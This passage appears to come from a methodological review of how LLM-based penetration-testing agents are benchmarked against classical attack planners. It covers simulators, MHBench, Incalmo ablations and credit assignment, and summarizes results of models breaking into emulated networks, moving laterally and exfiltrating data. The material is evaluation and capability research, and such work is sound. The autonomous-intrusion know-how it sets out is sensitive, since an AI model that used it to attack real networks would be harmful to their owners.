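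### One planner, two baselines

A planner given the complete table for the three-machine network returns a three-step plan. This is mainly information about the test. It shows that a route exists and, if the planner guarantees shortest plans (Metric-FF does not), that the model contains no shorter one.

Singer and colleagues use a check of this kind on their own test networks, with a program that verifies that each network contains a valid path to every goal, so an agent's failure can't be due to an impossible task. They also wrote a minimal solution for each network by hand and compared the agents' logs with it. This full-map baseline can also make a success less impressive. If the shortest route has three steps, an agent that completes it has not demonstrated long-range planning, even if it spent many hours on the task.

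The same planner can also start with only *control-A* and no information that B exists. It then needs a library of general actions, such as looking for neighbouring machines or searching a machine for keys, and software to carry them out. After each action it replans using what it has discovered, as the original Caldera did and as Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues' program does.

Bounty Hunter can aim at a goal without a map because its library links kinds of facts, not particular machines. It can represent the rule that a key opens a machine before it has found any key. Each action has a small reward of its own, normally 1, and the goal has a reward of 1,000. An action also inherits part of the reward of whatever it makes possible, multiplied by 0.4 for every step of distance. An action that supplies something the goal needs is therefore worth

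$$1 + 0.4 \times 1000 = 401,$$

and an action one step further back is worth about 161. The program carries out the most valuable action whose preconditions hold. If that action fails, it tries another that could supply the same fact, as happened once during the three-machine run.

Now suppose that the library contains no action for the type of key on B. The full-map baseline still returns three steps, because whoever wrote the table included the key. The discovery baseline stops at B. The results differ because the discovery baseline has to explore the network and describe what it finds, work that was done in advance for the full-map baseline.

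The discovery baseline is the right comparison for testing whether a black-box agent can do something that existing automation cannot, though the result applies only to a particular library. An agent can hardly beat the full-map baseline unless it finds a route that the modeller left out. For Zero Energy, the full map might have to come from the agents' own successful runs, so the planner would be repeating what the agents had discovered.

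### Why published comparisons leave planners out

Happe and Cito found that the developers of only two of 18 prototypes had compared them with traditional security tools. Those tools were ZAP and Metasploit, a collection of exploits with software for running them, and neither is an attack planner. Peng and colleagues' much larger comparison in 2026 also had no planner, as both baselines were coding agents. Singer and colleagues did include a planner, running Caldera alongside the language-model systems on ten of their networks.

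Wang and colleagues left out traditional systems because "they neither offer reproducible implementations nor have automation capabilities." They add that several open toolkits can automate individual actions but can't plan. They left out ChainReactor, whose code is public, because of its narrow scope.

This is wrong as a statement about the whole field. Caldera is open source, and *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) lists it among the prominent open tools that imitate attackers on live systems. The Bounty Hunter add-on was public by 2024. Skandylas and Asplund released the core code of ADAPT, the tool they describe in *Automated Penetration Testing*, about a year before Wang and colleagues published their comparison.

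ADAPT automates attacks without a language model. It scans, ranks the possible targets and attacks by fixed formulas, runs the tools and updates its picture of the network. Skandylas and Asplund tested it on a virtual network from a university course in ethical hacking, giving it only an address range and a way to recognise the 11 hidden flags (strings that prove a machine or file has been reached). The course's laboratory work represents about three weeks of full-time study. ADAPT found all 11 flags and gained full control of every machine, and its longest attack chain had 12 actions.

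The complaint about reproducibility has more merit. Skandylas and Asplund provide ADAPT's intrusive components only to researchers who ask for them, and the course network is not openly available because students still take exams on it. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues published their planner but withheld the 22 actions behind their main result. Both teams wanted to limit misuse, which is reasonable, but an outsider cannot simply rerun the experiments with the public code.

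The choice of test probably matters as much as the availability of code, because a planner is an odd baseline for a test that requires little planning. Wang and colleagues drew 120 targets from a public collection, each simulating a flaw in a single application. Caldera assumes that the attacker is already inside, so much of its library would not apply to such targets. Nearly all the tests in Happe and Cito's review also targeted a single machine. They note that test designers often split a chain of attack steps into separate exercises, which removes the need for strategy.

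Computing costs are a weaker excuse for leaving out a planner. Singer and colleagues estimate that running every combination of 9 systems, 10 language models and 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. A planner would add no token charges and would not have to be rerun for each language model. Someone would have to spend hours preparing its actions, though, for a baseline that may well make the new system look less impressive.

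### Which way the errors run

A comparison can still be useful when the planner and the language model face different tasks, as long as we know which one the difference favors. The table shows this for the most likely differences.

| Mismatch | Side that looks too good | Effect on a claim that the agent is new |
|---|---|---|
| A plan counts as an intrusion | Planner | Understated |
| Only the planner receives the map | Planner | Understated |
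| Nobody counts the modelling work | Planner | Understated |
| The agent's training data contained the solution | Agent | Overstated |
| One success in several varied runs is enough | Agent | Overstated |

Happe and Cito mention exploits that can crash the target and make that machine unavailable for the rest of the route. A planner is not tested against this problem if nobody executes its output.

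A model may already know the route through a test network if its training data included a published walkthrough. Singer and colleagues suspect that public solutions explain part of language models' success on older security puzzles. Wang and colleagues excluded puzzles with many published solutions and disguised the targets they used so that an agent could not recognise them by name. Happe and Cito suggest changing the user names, machine names and passwords for each run, and planting unusual strings in the test that would reveal whether a model had trained on it.

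None of this removes a model's general knowledge of published vulnerabilities, and it probably shouldn't, because the agent uses that knowledge as the planner uses its action library. The comparison should exclude knowledge of where the weaknesses are in this particular network.

The errors can't cancel out. A planner with a map of the network and an agent with a memorised solution might get the same score, but we would learn very little from that about how capable either one is.

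### If modelling is the hard part

A serious objection to planner baselines is that they are uninformative. ADAPT took tens of milliseconds at most to choose each step, while its scanning and attack tools took nearly all the running time. Its success depended on a library of actions that Skandylas and Asplund, as they state openly, had stocked with everything the course network required. That was sensible for their aim, which was to test whether the program could find its way around the network and operate the tools. But on this view, ADAPT's result as a baseline measures how diligently its developers stocked the library, because removing one essential action would have made it fail, and they could have produced almost any score by editing the library.

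Wang and colleagues add, more generally, that penetration testing is open-ended, and that nobody has a satisfactory list of the actions it requires or of the facts needed to describe a target. A planner will lose on any network its list doesn't cover, and we can predict that loss before the test.

An evaluator wants to find out whether a given network requires anything outside the planner's library of actions. If a planner with a stock library gets through, the test did not require the agent to invent anything, and the agent's success is weak evidence of a new ability. If the planner stops, the evaluator can use its log to find where. Perhaps no scan revealed the next machine, the output contained a password that no rule recognised, or the library had no action for the flaw. An agent that passes the same point has done a piece of modelling that people previously had to do by hand, which is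 a much more specific finding than a higher score.

I think the reply succeeds if the developers freeze the library before they see the target. If they don't, the objection still holds, because they can supply the missing piece themselves. A person also has to read the log, because a planner can fail for reasons unrelated to how hard the network is to model. In Singer and colleagues' tests, for example, Caldera frequently attacked the computer it was running from, which is a defect in how it chooses actions.

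Bounty Hunter could provide a clean version of this test. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues ran the planner with the stock library and their 22 additions together. A second run on the same network without the additions would show how much of the result depended on the extra human work.

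## Reading results from simulated networks

A network simulator defines every attack step an agent can use, so a planner's library can match the agent's options exactly, which is hard to arrange on real software. Simulated runs are also quick and cheap, so researchers can repeat them thousands of times.

### What the simulators contain

NASim (Network Attack Simulator) reads a network from a configuration file. The file lists the subnetworks and their connections, the firewall rules, and each machine's operating system, services and processes. Each exploit is a single entry that specifies the service and operating system it works on, its cost, its chance of success and the level of access it gives. Some machines have a value, and the attacker's goal is to take those over.

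Microsoft's CyberBattleSim represents a network as a graph of machines, each with services, firewall rules and vulnerabilities (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, *The MAL Simulator*, 2026). The attacker can take three kinds of action: exploit a weakness on a machine it controls, exploit one on another machine, or connect to a machine with a stolen credential.

*Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukàš and colleagues, 2023) introduced NetSecGame, in which an attacker can scan a network, look for services, exploit a service, search a machine for data and copy data elsewhere. The attacker sees only what it has found so far and wins by copying one particular piece of data to a server on the internet. Researchers can switch on a defender that may end the game if the attacker repeats actions too often.

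In NASim, an exploit succeeds if a random number falls below a set probability, such as 0.8. Simulators like this replace the executor and the perceptor, so they test only the planner. According to *AEGIS*, attackers trained in simulators transfer poorly to real environments. Nyberg's team based its simulation on an emulated network but tested its attackers only in the simulation, and acknowledges that this cannot fully establish how they would perform on the emulated network.

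A planner is a natural reference here because the rules are already preconditions and effects, and translating them into PDDL is close to clerical work. The search is often easy too. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) estimate that a NetSecGame network with 11 machines has about 7.8 × 10¹⁷ possible states. But attackers in NetSecGame never lose what they have gained, so a planner can simply collect facts, as Ammann and colleagues proposed in 2002. There are 94 facts to collect: 4 subnetworks, 11 machines to discover and 11 to control, 13 services, and 5 pieces of data that could each be on any of the 11 machines. With the 1,034 possible actions that Lukáš's team counts, the planner needs at most

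$$94 \times 1034 \approx 97{,}000$$

checks to find out whether the goal is within reach. An ordinary laptop can do that in about a second.

### Scripts against a learner on six NASim networks

In August 2026, Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues published *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, which shows how much a baseline can matter. They had a language model write three attack scripts in Python for six NASim networks. One network was NASim's standard small example, and a language model had generated the other five. The first script probed every machine in turn. The second spread from machines it already controlled, checking the firewall rules as it went, and the third went straight for the valuable machines. Each script ran 1,000 times on each network. The first succeeded in 80.0% of its 6,000 runs, the second in 94.5% and the third in 80.9%.

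The baseline, Double Q-learning, failed on four of the six networks. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action eventually leads to in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every attempt. The "double" version keeps two estimates because a single one tends to be too high.

Most of this gap probably comes from a difference in available information. The language model's prompt contained the network's configuration, including the connections, the exploits and their odds. The Q-learning program had to discover by trial which actions were useful, and Kampakis and colleagues blame its failures on rewards that came too rarely to learn from. The second script also started from machines it treated as already compromised.

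The Q-learning program acted on NASim directly, but the language model was prompted to write code that would emulate the network and report whether the attack had succeeded. The scripts may therefore have applied their own version of NASim's rules, so the two may not have been tested on the same task.

The run counts are also badly matched. Q-learning has one recorded result per network, so its success rate on each could only be 0% or 100%. If its true rate were 60% on every network, six single runs would still produce two or fewer successes about 18% of the time. The scripts have 18,000 runs, but rerunning a finished script mostly averages out the chance involved in whether its exploits succeed. The language model contributed only three script designs, a far smaller sample.

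Kampakis and colleagues also claim a speed-up of 25,000 to 50,000 times. They compare the time a finished script takes to run (0.02 to 0.06 seconds) with the time Q-learning took to train (15 to 29 minutes). This leaves out the time the language model spent writing the script, and a trained Q-learning program also chooses its actions almost instantly.

They ran no classical planner, and one might well have beaten the scripts. In the sample configuration they print, the exploits work 70% or 80% of the time and the attacker has 1,000 steps. If attempts are independent, the probability that an exploit with a 70% success rate fails ten times in a row is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. A planner that found a route and retried every failed step would almost always reach its goal. The first and third scripts succeeded in only 58% to 90% of runs on the generated networks, so they may have stopped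 too early.

The finished scripts contain no language model. The best one takes a description of a network, works out which connections the firewall allows and looks for a chain of exploits, so it is more or less an attack planner. On this reading, the study compared a planner with a learner, and the planner did better because it had the network description.

The study supports the narrower claim that a language model with a full description of a small network can write a program that finds attacks in it. This saves a programmer some work, and could be a real help to someone who can't program. The study is not evidence that the model could get through an unmapped network, or that it plans better than Metric-FF did in 2005. Kampakis and colleagues note that their tests mainly check reachability and leave out the intrusion detection and rate limits of a real company's network.

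### Agents that have to explore

An agent in NetSecGame or CyberBattleSim acts one step at a time and has to gather information as it goes, which makes the test better. In 2023, Rigaki and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 60 steps to steal data from a NetSecGame network with five servers and five client machines. With the defender switched off, GPT-4 won all 30 games. A Q-learning program that had practised for 50,000 games won 59%, and a program that chose valid actions at random won 19%. When they forbade the random program to repeat an action, it won 41%. A planner that collects facts avoids such repeats without being given the rule, because repeating a successful step adds no new fact.

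With the defender on, GPT-4 won only 50% of its games and Q-learning won 71%. Q-learning had probably learned through practice to avoid the repetition that triggers the defender, while GPT-4's instructions contained nothing about avoiding it.

The same team tried GPT-4 on a CyberBattleSim network arranged as a chain, in which each machine leads to the next. GPT-4 had tended to declare victory with one machine left, so the researchers told it, falsely, that there were more than 20 computers. It then won all ten games, in 31 steps on average. A neural network trained by Q-learning for just 50 games also won every time, averaging 22.3 steps, close to the minimum of 22. A program that acted at random but used any credential it found never won within 100 steps.

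*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on a similar chain of 12 machines and on a less regular network, ToyCTF. In its text version of CyberBattleSim, the model reads a description of the network found so far, types an action and reads the result, for up to 100 steps. The "winning rate" is the share of machines captured, averaged over five runs, so a model that never leaves its starting machine scores 8% on the chain.

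Llama 3.3 70B and three configurations of Claude Sonnet captured the whole chain network every time. On ToyCTF, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet captured everything, in 75 steps on average, while Llama 3.3 70B captured 33%. The only baseline, which picked actions at random, captured 19% of the chain and 22% of ToyCTF, more than GPT-3.5 captured on either.

Beating random choice shows little skill, especially on the chain, which a small trained network had already mastered in 2023. Step counts are more informative. Llama 3.3 70B finished the chain in 24 steps in three of its five runs, close to the 22-step minimum for the 2023 version, while the Claude configurations averaged between 43 and 57. A planner that guarantees shortest plans could find the minimum for ToyCTF, which would let us judge whether 75 steps is good.

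Lukáš's team came closer to testing a language model against a rule-based attacker. In March 2026, they trained several programs on five copies of a NetSecGame network that differed only in their internet addresses, then tested them on a sixth copy. One program won every game on the familiar addresses but none on the new ones. Another used hand-written rules to replace each address with a description of the machine's role and to discard pointless actions, such as scanning the same machine twice. After 331,000 practice games, it won 66% of its games on the sixth copy. An agent using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, won 95% with no practice, and an agent that chose actions at random won 6%.

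The new addresses would not affect a planner with general actions like Bounty Hunter's, so the learner's drop from 100% to 0% does not indicate how a planner would perform. The 66% is a better estimate but probably too low, because that program still had to learn which action to choose and picked at random when several machines fitted the same description. A planner also never selects an action that its rules forbid, whereas 12 of the language model's 13 failures came from getting stuck on invalid actions.

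More studies should follow Lukáš and colleagues in publishing a table of the advantages some programs had over others, including prior training, hand-written rules and permission to keep learning during the test.

Search is not always the best method when the attacker has to explore. Nyberg and colleagues trained an attacker that reached its targets at lower cost than the search methods they tried, even on networks it was not trained on. But they did not test a language model, and their simulator and goals differ from those in the other studies, so we can't combine the results to rank language models against search.

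| Study and test | Language model | Best trained program | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigaki and colleagues, NetSecGame, no defender | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| Rigaki and colleagues, NetSecGame, defender | 50% | 71% | 2% |
| Rigaki and colleagues, CyberBattleSim chain | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, chain (machines captured) | 100% | Not run | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ToyCTF (machines captured) | 100% | Not run | 22% |
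| Lukáš and colleagues, NetSecGame, new addresses | 95% | 66% | 6% |

None of these tests included a classical planner.

### Planning problems outside security

Researchers in automated planning have compared the two directly by giving language models complete formal problems. A common one is Blocksworld, in which a hand must stack blocks in a required arrangement. PlanBench, a test set from 2023, includes Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. In related experiments, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-4 600 such problems in PDDL. GPT-4 solved 106, but only 3 when misleading words replaced the usual names. Changing the names does not affect a classical planner, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4 had solved problems by matching patterns rather than by reasoning.

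Newer models have overturned much of this. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared language models with planners on 360 new problems they generated in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and a separate program checked the plan. The planners were LAMA, a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners from the 2023 planning competition. Each had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. The researchers then replaced every name in the problems with a random string and ran the language models again.

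| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead depends on the choice of problems. It beat the planner Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Its biggest advantage came in Childsnack, a puzzle about making and serving sandwiches, where it solved 44 problems to the planner's 23. Without Childsnack, the planner would have led by 211 to 201. The language models also needed far more computing power than the planners, which typically finished in seconds.

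Even so, the result with random names is hard to explain as memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised puzzle in four of the domains. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so current scores are probably higher.

Two papers from October 2026 report results less favorable to language models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld problems that a simple exhaustive search could solve. The language model they tested produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40.0% with every fact renamed. It never refused to answer, but it proposed more malformed or impossible actions after the renaming.

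*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) described problems to language models in ordinary prose and checked the answers against a hidden PDDL version. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote out a whole plan, but no agent solved more than 40% when it acted step by step. Acting step by step should have been no harder, because an agent could plan everything from the description and then carry out the plan. Instead, the agents mostly acted without checking the current situation, and one impossible action ended the attempt. Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were old, which probably explains part of the contrast with Corrêa's results.

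### What carries over to attack planning

Attack models are often easier to search than planning puzzles such as block stacking. Picking up a block occupies the hand, and many moves undo earlier ones, whereas an intruder in NetSecGame keeps everything it gains. By 2002, planners could solve that kind of problem with little computation, and a language model that rivals competition-winning planners on harder problems should be able to solve it too. A high score on a simulated network is therefore weak evidence of a new capability if the attacker has a map of the network.

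If the attacker has to explore, the language model's advantage may come mainly from the meaning of the words. Simulators use real names for services, and CyberBattleSim has an action for searching a machine's command history. A model trained on text about security can predict that this might turn up a password, while a Q-learning program has to learn it by trial and error. Lukáš and colleagues changed the addresses but not the meaning of the services. Replacing the service and action names with random strings, as Corrêa and colleagues did for puzzles, would show how much of the 95% depended on this knowledge. A lower score wouldn't make the model any less dangerous, since names on real networks are informative too. It would suggest that the model's advantage over a planner comes from knowledge of attacks rather than better search.

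Planners are also better than language models at establishing that no attack exists. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* lists among planners' strengths a guarantee of finding a plan if one exists. That guarantee assumes enough time, and Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 problems unsolved after half an hour on each. But a planner can search a NetSecGame network completely, whereas the language models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised an impossible goal in fewer than one attempt in ten. A language model's failure to break in is therefore much weaker evidence that no attack exists than a planner's failure after a complete search.

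## Reading results from emulated networks

An attacker on an emulated network needs an executor and a perceptor as well as a planner. Few researchers have run language-model systems and an attack program without a language model on the same emulated networks. The fullest attempt is *Incalmo*, by Singer and colleagues, from a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. An early version had 10 test networks, and the November 2025 version has 40. *Beyond Automation* (2026) cites the work as appearing at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

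Every language model in it dates from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The design is still worth examining closely, because readers can easily credit the main result to the wrong component.

### Forty networks with known flaws

Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 networks with between 22 and 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, basing some on public reports of real attacks, such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and others on simple shapes like a chain or a star. A program generated the other 30. For each one, it created two to four subnetworks, connected them at random and picked some of the machines beyond the entry point as goals. It then drew a route from the attacker to each goal and put a flaw on each link, such as an exposed password or a service with a published vulnerability.

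The attacker must copy critical data out of the network or gain full control of critical machines. Each network has between 2 and 48 of these assets. All the vulnerabilities are publicly known, nobody defends the network, and each attacking system gets five trials of up to 75 minutes.

The program in effect writes an attack graph and then builds a network to match it. A baseline planner given the full map would therefore get a perfect score in theory, and that score would not help us assess the other attackers. The hard part is discovering the links and getting the exploits to work.

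The number of machines can be misleading too. In the Equifax network, 48 of the 50 machines are databases that an attacker reaches in the same way, so much of the intrusion is one short routine repeated 48 times. *RangeFactory* (2026) tests the effect of size more directly, on a different set of networks. It places each of 287 three-machine attack chains in four different surroundings, which makes 1,148 networks. Four attack agents had up to an hour per run. A larger surrounding network had only a moderate effect on whether they finished, but it greatly increased the effort they spent exploring irrelevant machines.

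### Caldera beside the older language-model systems

Singer and colleagues first compared existing systems on ten of the networks. They used Caldera to represent attackers without a language model. They tried several of Caldera's strategies for choosing the next action but show results only for the most exhaustive one. The language-model systems included PentestGPT, CyberSecEval 3, CAI and ExpertPromptShell, which gives a model a command shell and the expert-assisted prompt.

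ExpertPromptShell did best, obtaining at least one critical asset on two of the ten networks. No other system, including Caldera, made substantial progress on any of them.

Some of the failures were as basic as Caldera's attacks on its own machine. PentestGPT gave up after six commands at most. ExpertPromptShell kept going but wasted much of its effort. On the two networks where it did best, between 47% and 90% of its commands had nothing to do with the attack, depending on the model and the network, and 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks used incorrect commands. (The first range probably overstates how bad its judgement was. The team counted a command as irrelevant if it matched nothing in their reference solution, after checking for alternative routes. An attacker without a map has to look in some places that turn out to be empty.)

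Caldera made no progress on MHBench, but I don't think this baseline shows that a language model that does make progress has a new capability. Caldera attacked its own machine, so it hardly reached the point where planning matters. It is also meant for an attacker who is already inside the network, whereas the attacker in MHBench starts outside. If Caldera had no working action for the first break-in, every strategy would have failed at that step.

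A more selective strategy might have got further within the 75-minute limit, but we can't check because the published results show only the most exhaustive one. Showing only that strategy is reasonable when there is plenty of time, since it should eventually try whatever the others would.

### What Incalmo does for the model

Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, a system in which the language model chooses tasks instead of writing the attack commands itself. The five kinds of task are scanning, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information and copying data out. Conventional software turns each task into commands and runs them.

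Incalmo also keeps a structured record of the network, which it updates from the output of each command, so the model doesn't have to read and remember that output. A separate service builds an attack graph from the record and can search it for routes to a particular machine and recommend what to do next. The search is brute force, which the team found fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines.

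In Incalmo, conventional software does all the execution and perception and some of the planning. When the model issues a command to move to another machine, the software uses the attack graph to find a way in. It also finds the shortest path when the model issues a command to copy data out. Incalmo uses code from Caldera to control the machines it has captured.

The team ran Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell, both with Claude Sonnet 4, on all 40 networks. Incalmo succeeded on 37 and ExpertPromptShell on 3. Incalmo took every database in the Equifax network in 54 minutes.

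Success again requires only one critical asset in one of the five trials. This is a lenient standard, but Incalmo met it in all five trials on 28 of the 37 networks where it succeeded, so at most nine of its successes depended on having several attempts.

Incalmo was more reliable than thorough. It obtained all the critical assets on only 9 networks, and at least half of them on 21. Even these figures slightly overstate its performance, since they combine the assets it obtained across all five trials. ExpertPromptShell never obtained more than 24% of a network's assets and didn't succeed in all five trials on any network.

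The language model seems to have caused much of what Incalmo missed. In some trials it stopped after taking one asset. In many, it did not query the attack graph for remaining routes, though it could have. The three complete failures were on networks that the attacker had to scan from both inside and outside. Singer and colleagues think the model did not account for the fact that scans from different places can give different results, although they also suggest that a better attack-graph service could fix this.

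### Taking the system apart

The team ran ablations on the ten networks from the first comparison, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The full system succeeded on six to nine of the networks, depending on the model.

Without the five high-level tasks, no model succeeded on any network. The models still had the record and the attack graph, and the five tasks were replaced with 19 smaller actions, also ready-made. Badly written exploits therefore can't be the only reason the models failed. They had to choose, order and fill in more of the steps themselves, and much of that is planning.

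Cutting off the model's access to the record and the attack graph lowered performance less. Incalmo then succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. But this doesn't show how Incalmo would do without an attack graph, because the software that carried out the tasks still used the graph.

Smaller models did nearly as well as larger ones. Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks with small models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, while ExpertPromptShell succeeded on two with larger models. Singer and colleagues conclude that how Incalmo divides the work matters more than model size, which seems right.

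The reported token counts support the same conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote at most about 700 tokens in an attack, or perhaps 500 words, and still succeeded on at least six of the ten networks. Only a limited amount of strategy fits into 500 words, so most of the detail must have come from the software.

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose the tasks and carried them all out, and it failed on all three networks tested this way. It did much better when it handled only one kind of task and conventional software did the rest. For example, the system succeeded on all three networks when Sonnet 3.5 handled only the moves between machines.

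This could happen because the chances of success multiply along a chain. If each of five tasks works 70% of the time, all five will work only about 17% of the time. The team also limited the model to ten interactions per task to reduce cost, which may have hurt its performance.

### The comparison nobody has reported

The table shows what did the choosing and what did the executing in each case.

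| System | What chose the next task | What carried it out | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldera | Fixed strategy | Conventional software | No substantial progress on 10 |
| ExpertPromptShell | Language model | Language model, through a shell | 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo | Language model, helped by graph search | Conventional software | 37 of 40 |
| Incalmo, model executing every task | Language model, helped by graph search | Language model | 0 of 3 |
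| Incalmo without a language model | Search rule | Conventional software | Not reported |

We need the last row to measure how much the language model contributed to the 37 successes. It would show results for the same system on the same networks, with a search rule instead of the language model choosing the tasks. Caldera isn't a substitute because, besides having no language model, it differs from Incalmo in its actions and record-keeping.

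Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 with and without the Incalmo toolkit on the Equifax network. Without it, the model stopped before finding the target machines. With it, the model took all 48 databases. Anthropic reads this as a sign that "the strategic reasoning was present" in Sonnet 3.5 once software handled the lower-level actions. But Incalmo also supplied some of the strategy, since its attack graph can recommend the next step. The result therefore doesn't show whether Sonnet 3.5 reasoned its way through the network or mostly followed the graph's recommendations.

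The trials give reasons to expect a search rule to do well. In the team's worked example on the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 captured one web server, found no way onward from it and tried the other. The network had only two web servers, so any systematic search would have done the same. In another trial, Haiku 3.5 lost 35 minutes by capturing 15 web servers twice. A program that keeps a list of what it controls would have no reason to do this. A search also wouldn't stop at the first asset unless somebody programmed it to.

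On the other hand, a language model can notice why a step failed and change course, and it may guess correctly which machines to search first. That could matter with a 75-minute limit. A search rule might also waste the time trying everything, and Caldera's poor results are at least a warning of this.

I still expect the search rule to do well here, because Incalmo has a task for each of the few kinds of flaw used by the program that generated most of MHBench's networks. In June 2025, when MHBench had ten networks, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of Incalmo's tools with those scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. A high score for the search rule would then show that a language model has little left to do on MHBench once somebody has supplied the right tools. Search might still not be enough on a network that nobody had prepared for.

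If the search rule did badly, the 37 successes would be much better evidence of the language model's capability, because the model would have added something that a search over the same record and actions could not.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The ablation in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* tests different ways of helping a language-model agent, but every version keeps the model. Later tests on MHBench did the reverse, keeping the model and removing Incalmo.

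### Newer models without Incalmo

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reports results for several Claude models on nine of the networks. The models had a command shell on a standard Linux machine for security testers. Anthropic left Incalmo out because the models had improved. At least one model obtained a critical asset on four of the networks, and none did on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its predecessors on almost every measure, and it obtained assets on networks where no earlier model had succeeded.

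It was inconsistent, though, succeeding in two of five trials on the Equifax network, and the attack that Anthropic describes in detail reached only a few of the 48 databases. Anthropic took the five blank results as a sign of a critical gap in the model's ability to run whole operations by itself, but expected specialised toolkits to become less necessary as models improved.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on eight MHBench networks in April 2026, with 60 minutes per session. They used CAI, a general scaffold from Alias Robotics, the company where several of them work. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%. It captured every flag on the four smaller networks, 20 of 30 on a network called Enterprise A and 8 of 25 on a star-shaped network. These figures imply that it captured none of the 70 flags on the other two.

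We can't compare the 41% directly with Incalmo's 37 out of 40, because some of the eight networks were much smaller than the ones Singer and colleagues used, including an Equifax network with six machines, and the scoring was different. On Enterprise A, for example, Opus 4.6 captured the flags on the web servers and employees' machines but never found a way into the part of the network that held the databases. Singer and colleagues count only the databases as critical assets on that network, so this run would score zero under their rule.

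The flag counts are more informative when we compare models with each other. Alias Robotics' smaller model, alias2-mini, ran in the same scaffold and captured no flags on any of the eight networks. Changing the model took the score from 67 flags to none, whereas ten quite different models got broadly similar results with Incalmo. We therefore learn more about a model from its MHBench score when it works without Incalmo. Since April, newer models have completed harder ranges built by AISI, and they would probably score well above 41% on these networks.

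Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also added defenders, which MHBench lacks. They had language-model agents defend the six-machine Equifax network and Enterprise A while Opus 4.6 attacked. Guarding a single machine on Enterprise A made little difference, and the attacker still took between 18 and 21 flags. When the defenders controlled every machine, the attacker took none on either network. On Enterprise A, the defenders did this by blocking traffic until every server was unreachable, which would also have stopped a planner and might have cut off the company's customers.

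As models get better at operating tools, they may come to need help with planning instead. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports an ablation with GPT-5.2 on GOAD, a practice network with several machines. The model captured two machines with a plain shell, and better tools didn't change that. Adding a component that helps the model decide which lines of attack to pursue and which to abandon raised the total to three, and a memory system raised it to four. But on a separate set of security puzzles, the better tools brought the largest gain, from 54 to 68 points.

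This is roughly the opposite of what Singer and colleagues found with Sonnet 3.5, which could choose tasks within Incalmo but couldn't carry them all out. GPT-5.2 is a much newer model, which may explain the difference. However, a gain of one machine is weak evidence, and because the components were added one after another, a different order might have made a different component appear responsible.

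## Assigning credit when a planner and a language model work together

Suppose that a language model working alone breaks into 3 of 10 test networks. A planner, with conventional software to carry out its steps, breaks into 5, and the planner and model together break into 9. Adding the planner to the model gains 6 networks, and adding the model to the planner gains 4. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 10, more than the 9 networks the combined system broke into.

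The credit depends on which part we count first. If the model comes first, it gets 3 networks and the planner gets the other 6. If the planner comes first, it gets 5 and the model gets 4. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, settles this by averaging over both orders. With $v$ for the number of networks, $M$ for the model and $P$ for the planner, the planner's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(P) + v(M{+}P) - v(M)\,] = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 9 - 3) = 5.5,$$

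which leaves 3.5 for the model.

Assigning credit requires three results, and experiments on combined systems tend to leave out $v(P)$, the result for the planner without a language model. Incalmo's ablations leave it out too. Without it, we can't calculate $v(M{+}P) - v(P)$, the amount the model adds to existing automation, which we need to judge whether the model can do something new.

### CheckMate and Claude Code

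*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (December 2025) reports two attempts to separate the contributions of a system's parts. Wang and colleagues scored each attack on their 120 single-application targets against eleven milestones. The first few cover finding the target's services and confirming a weak point. The seventh is an interactive session on the target with an ordinary user's rights, and the later ones include gaining administrator's rights, stealing credentials and moving to another machine. People compared the record of each attack with the known solution to decide which milestones the attack had reached.

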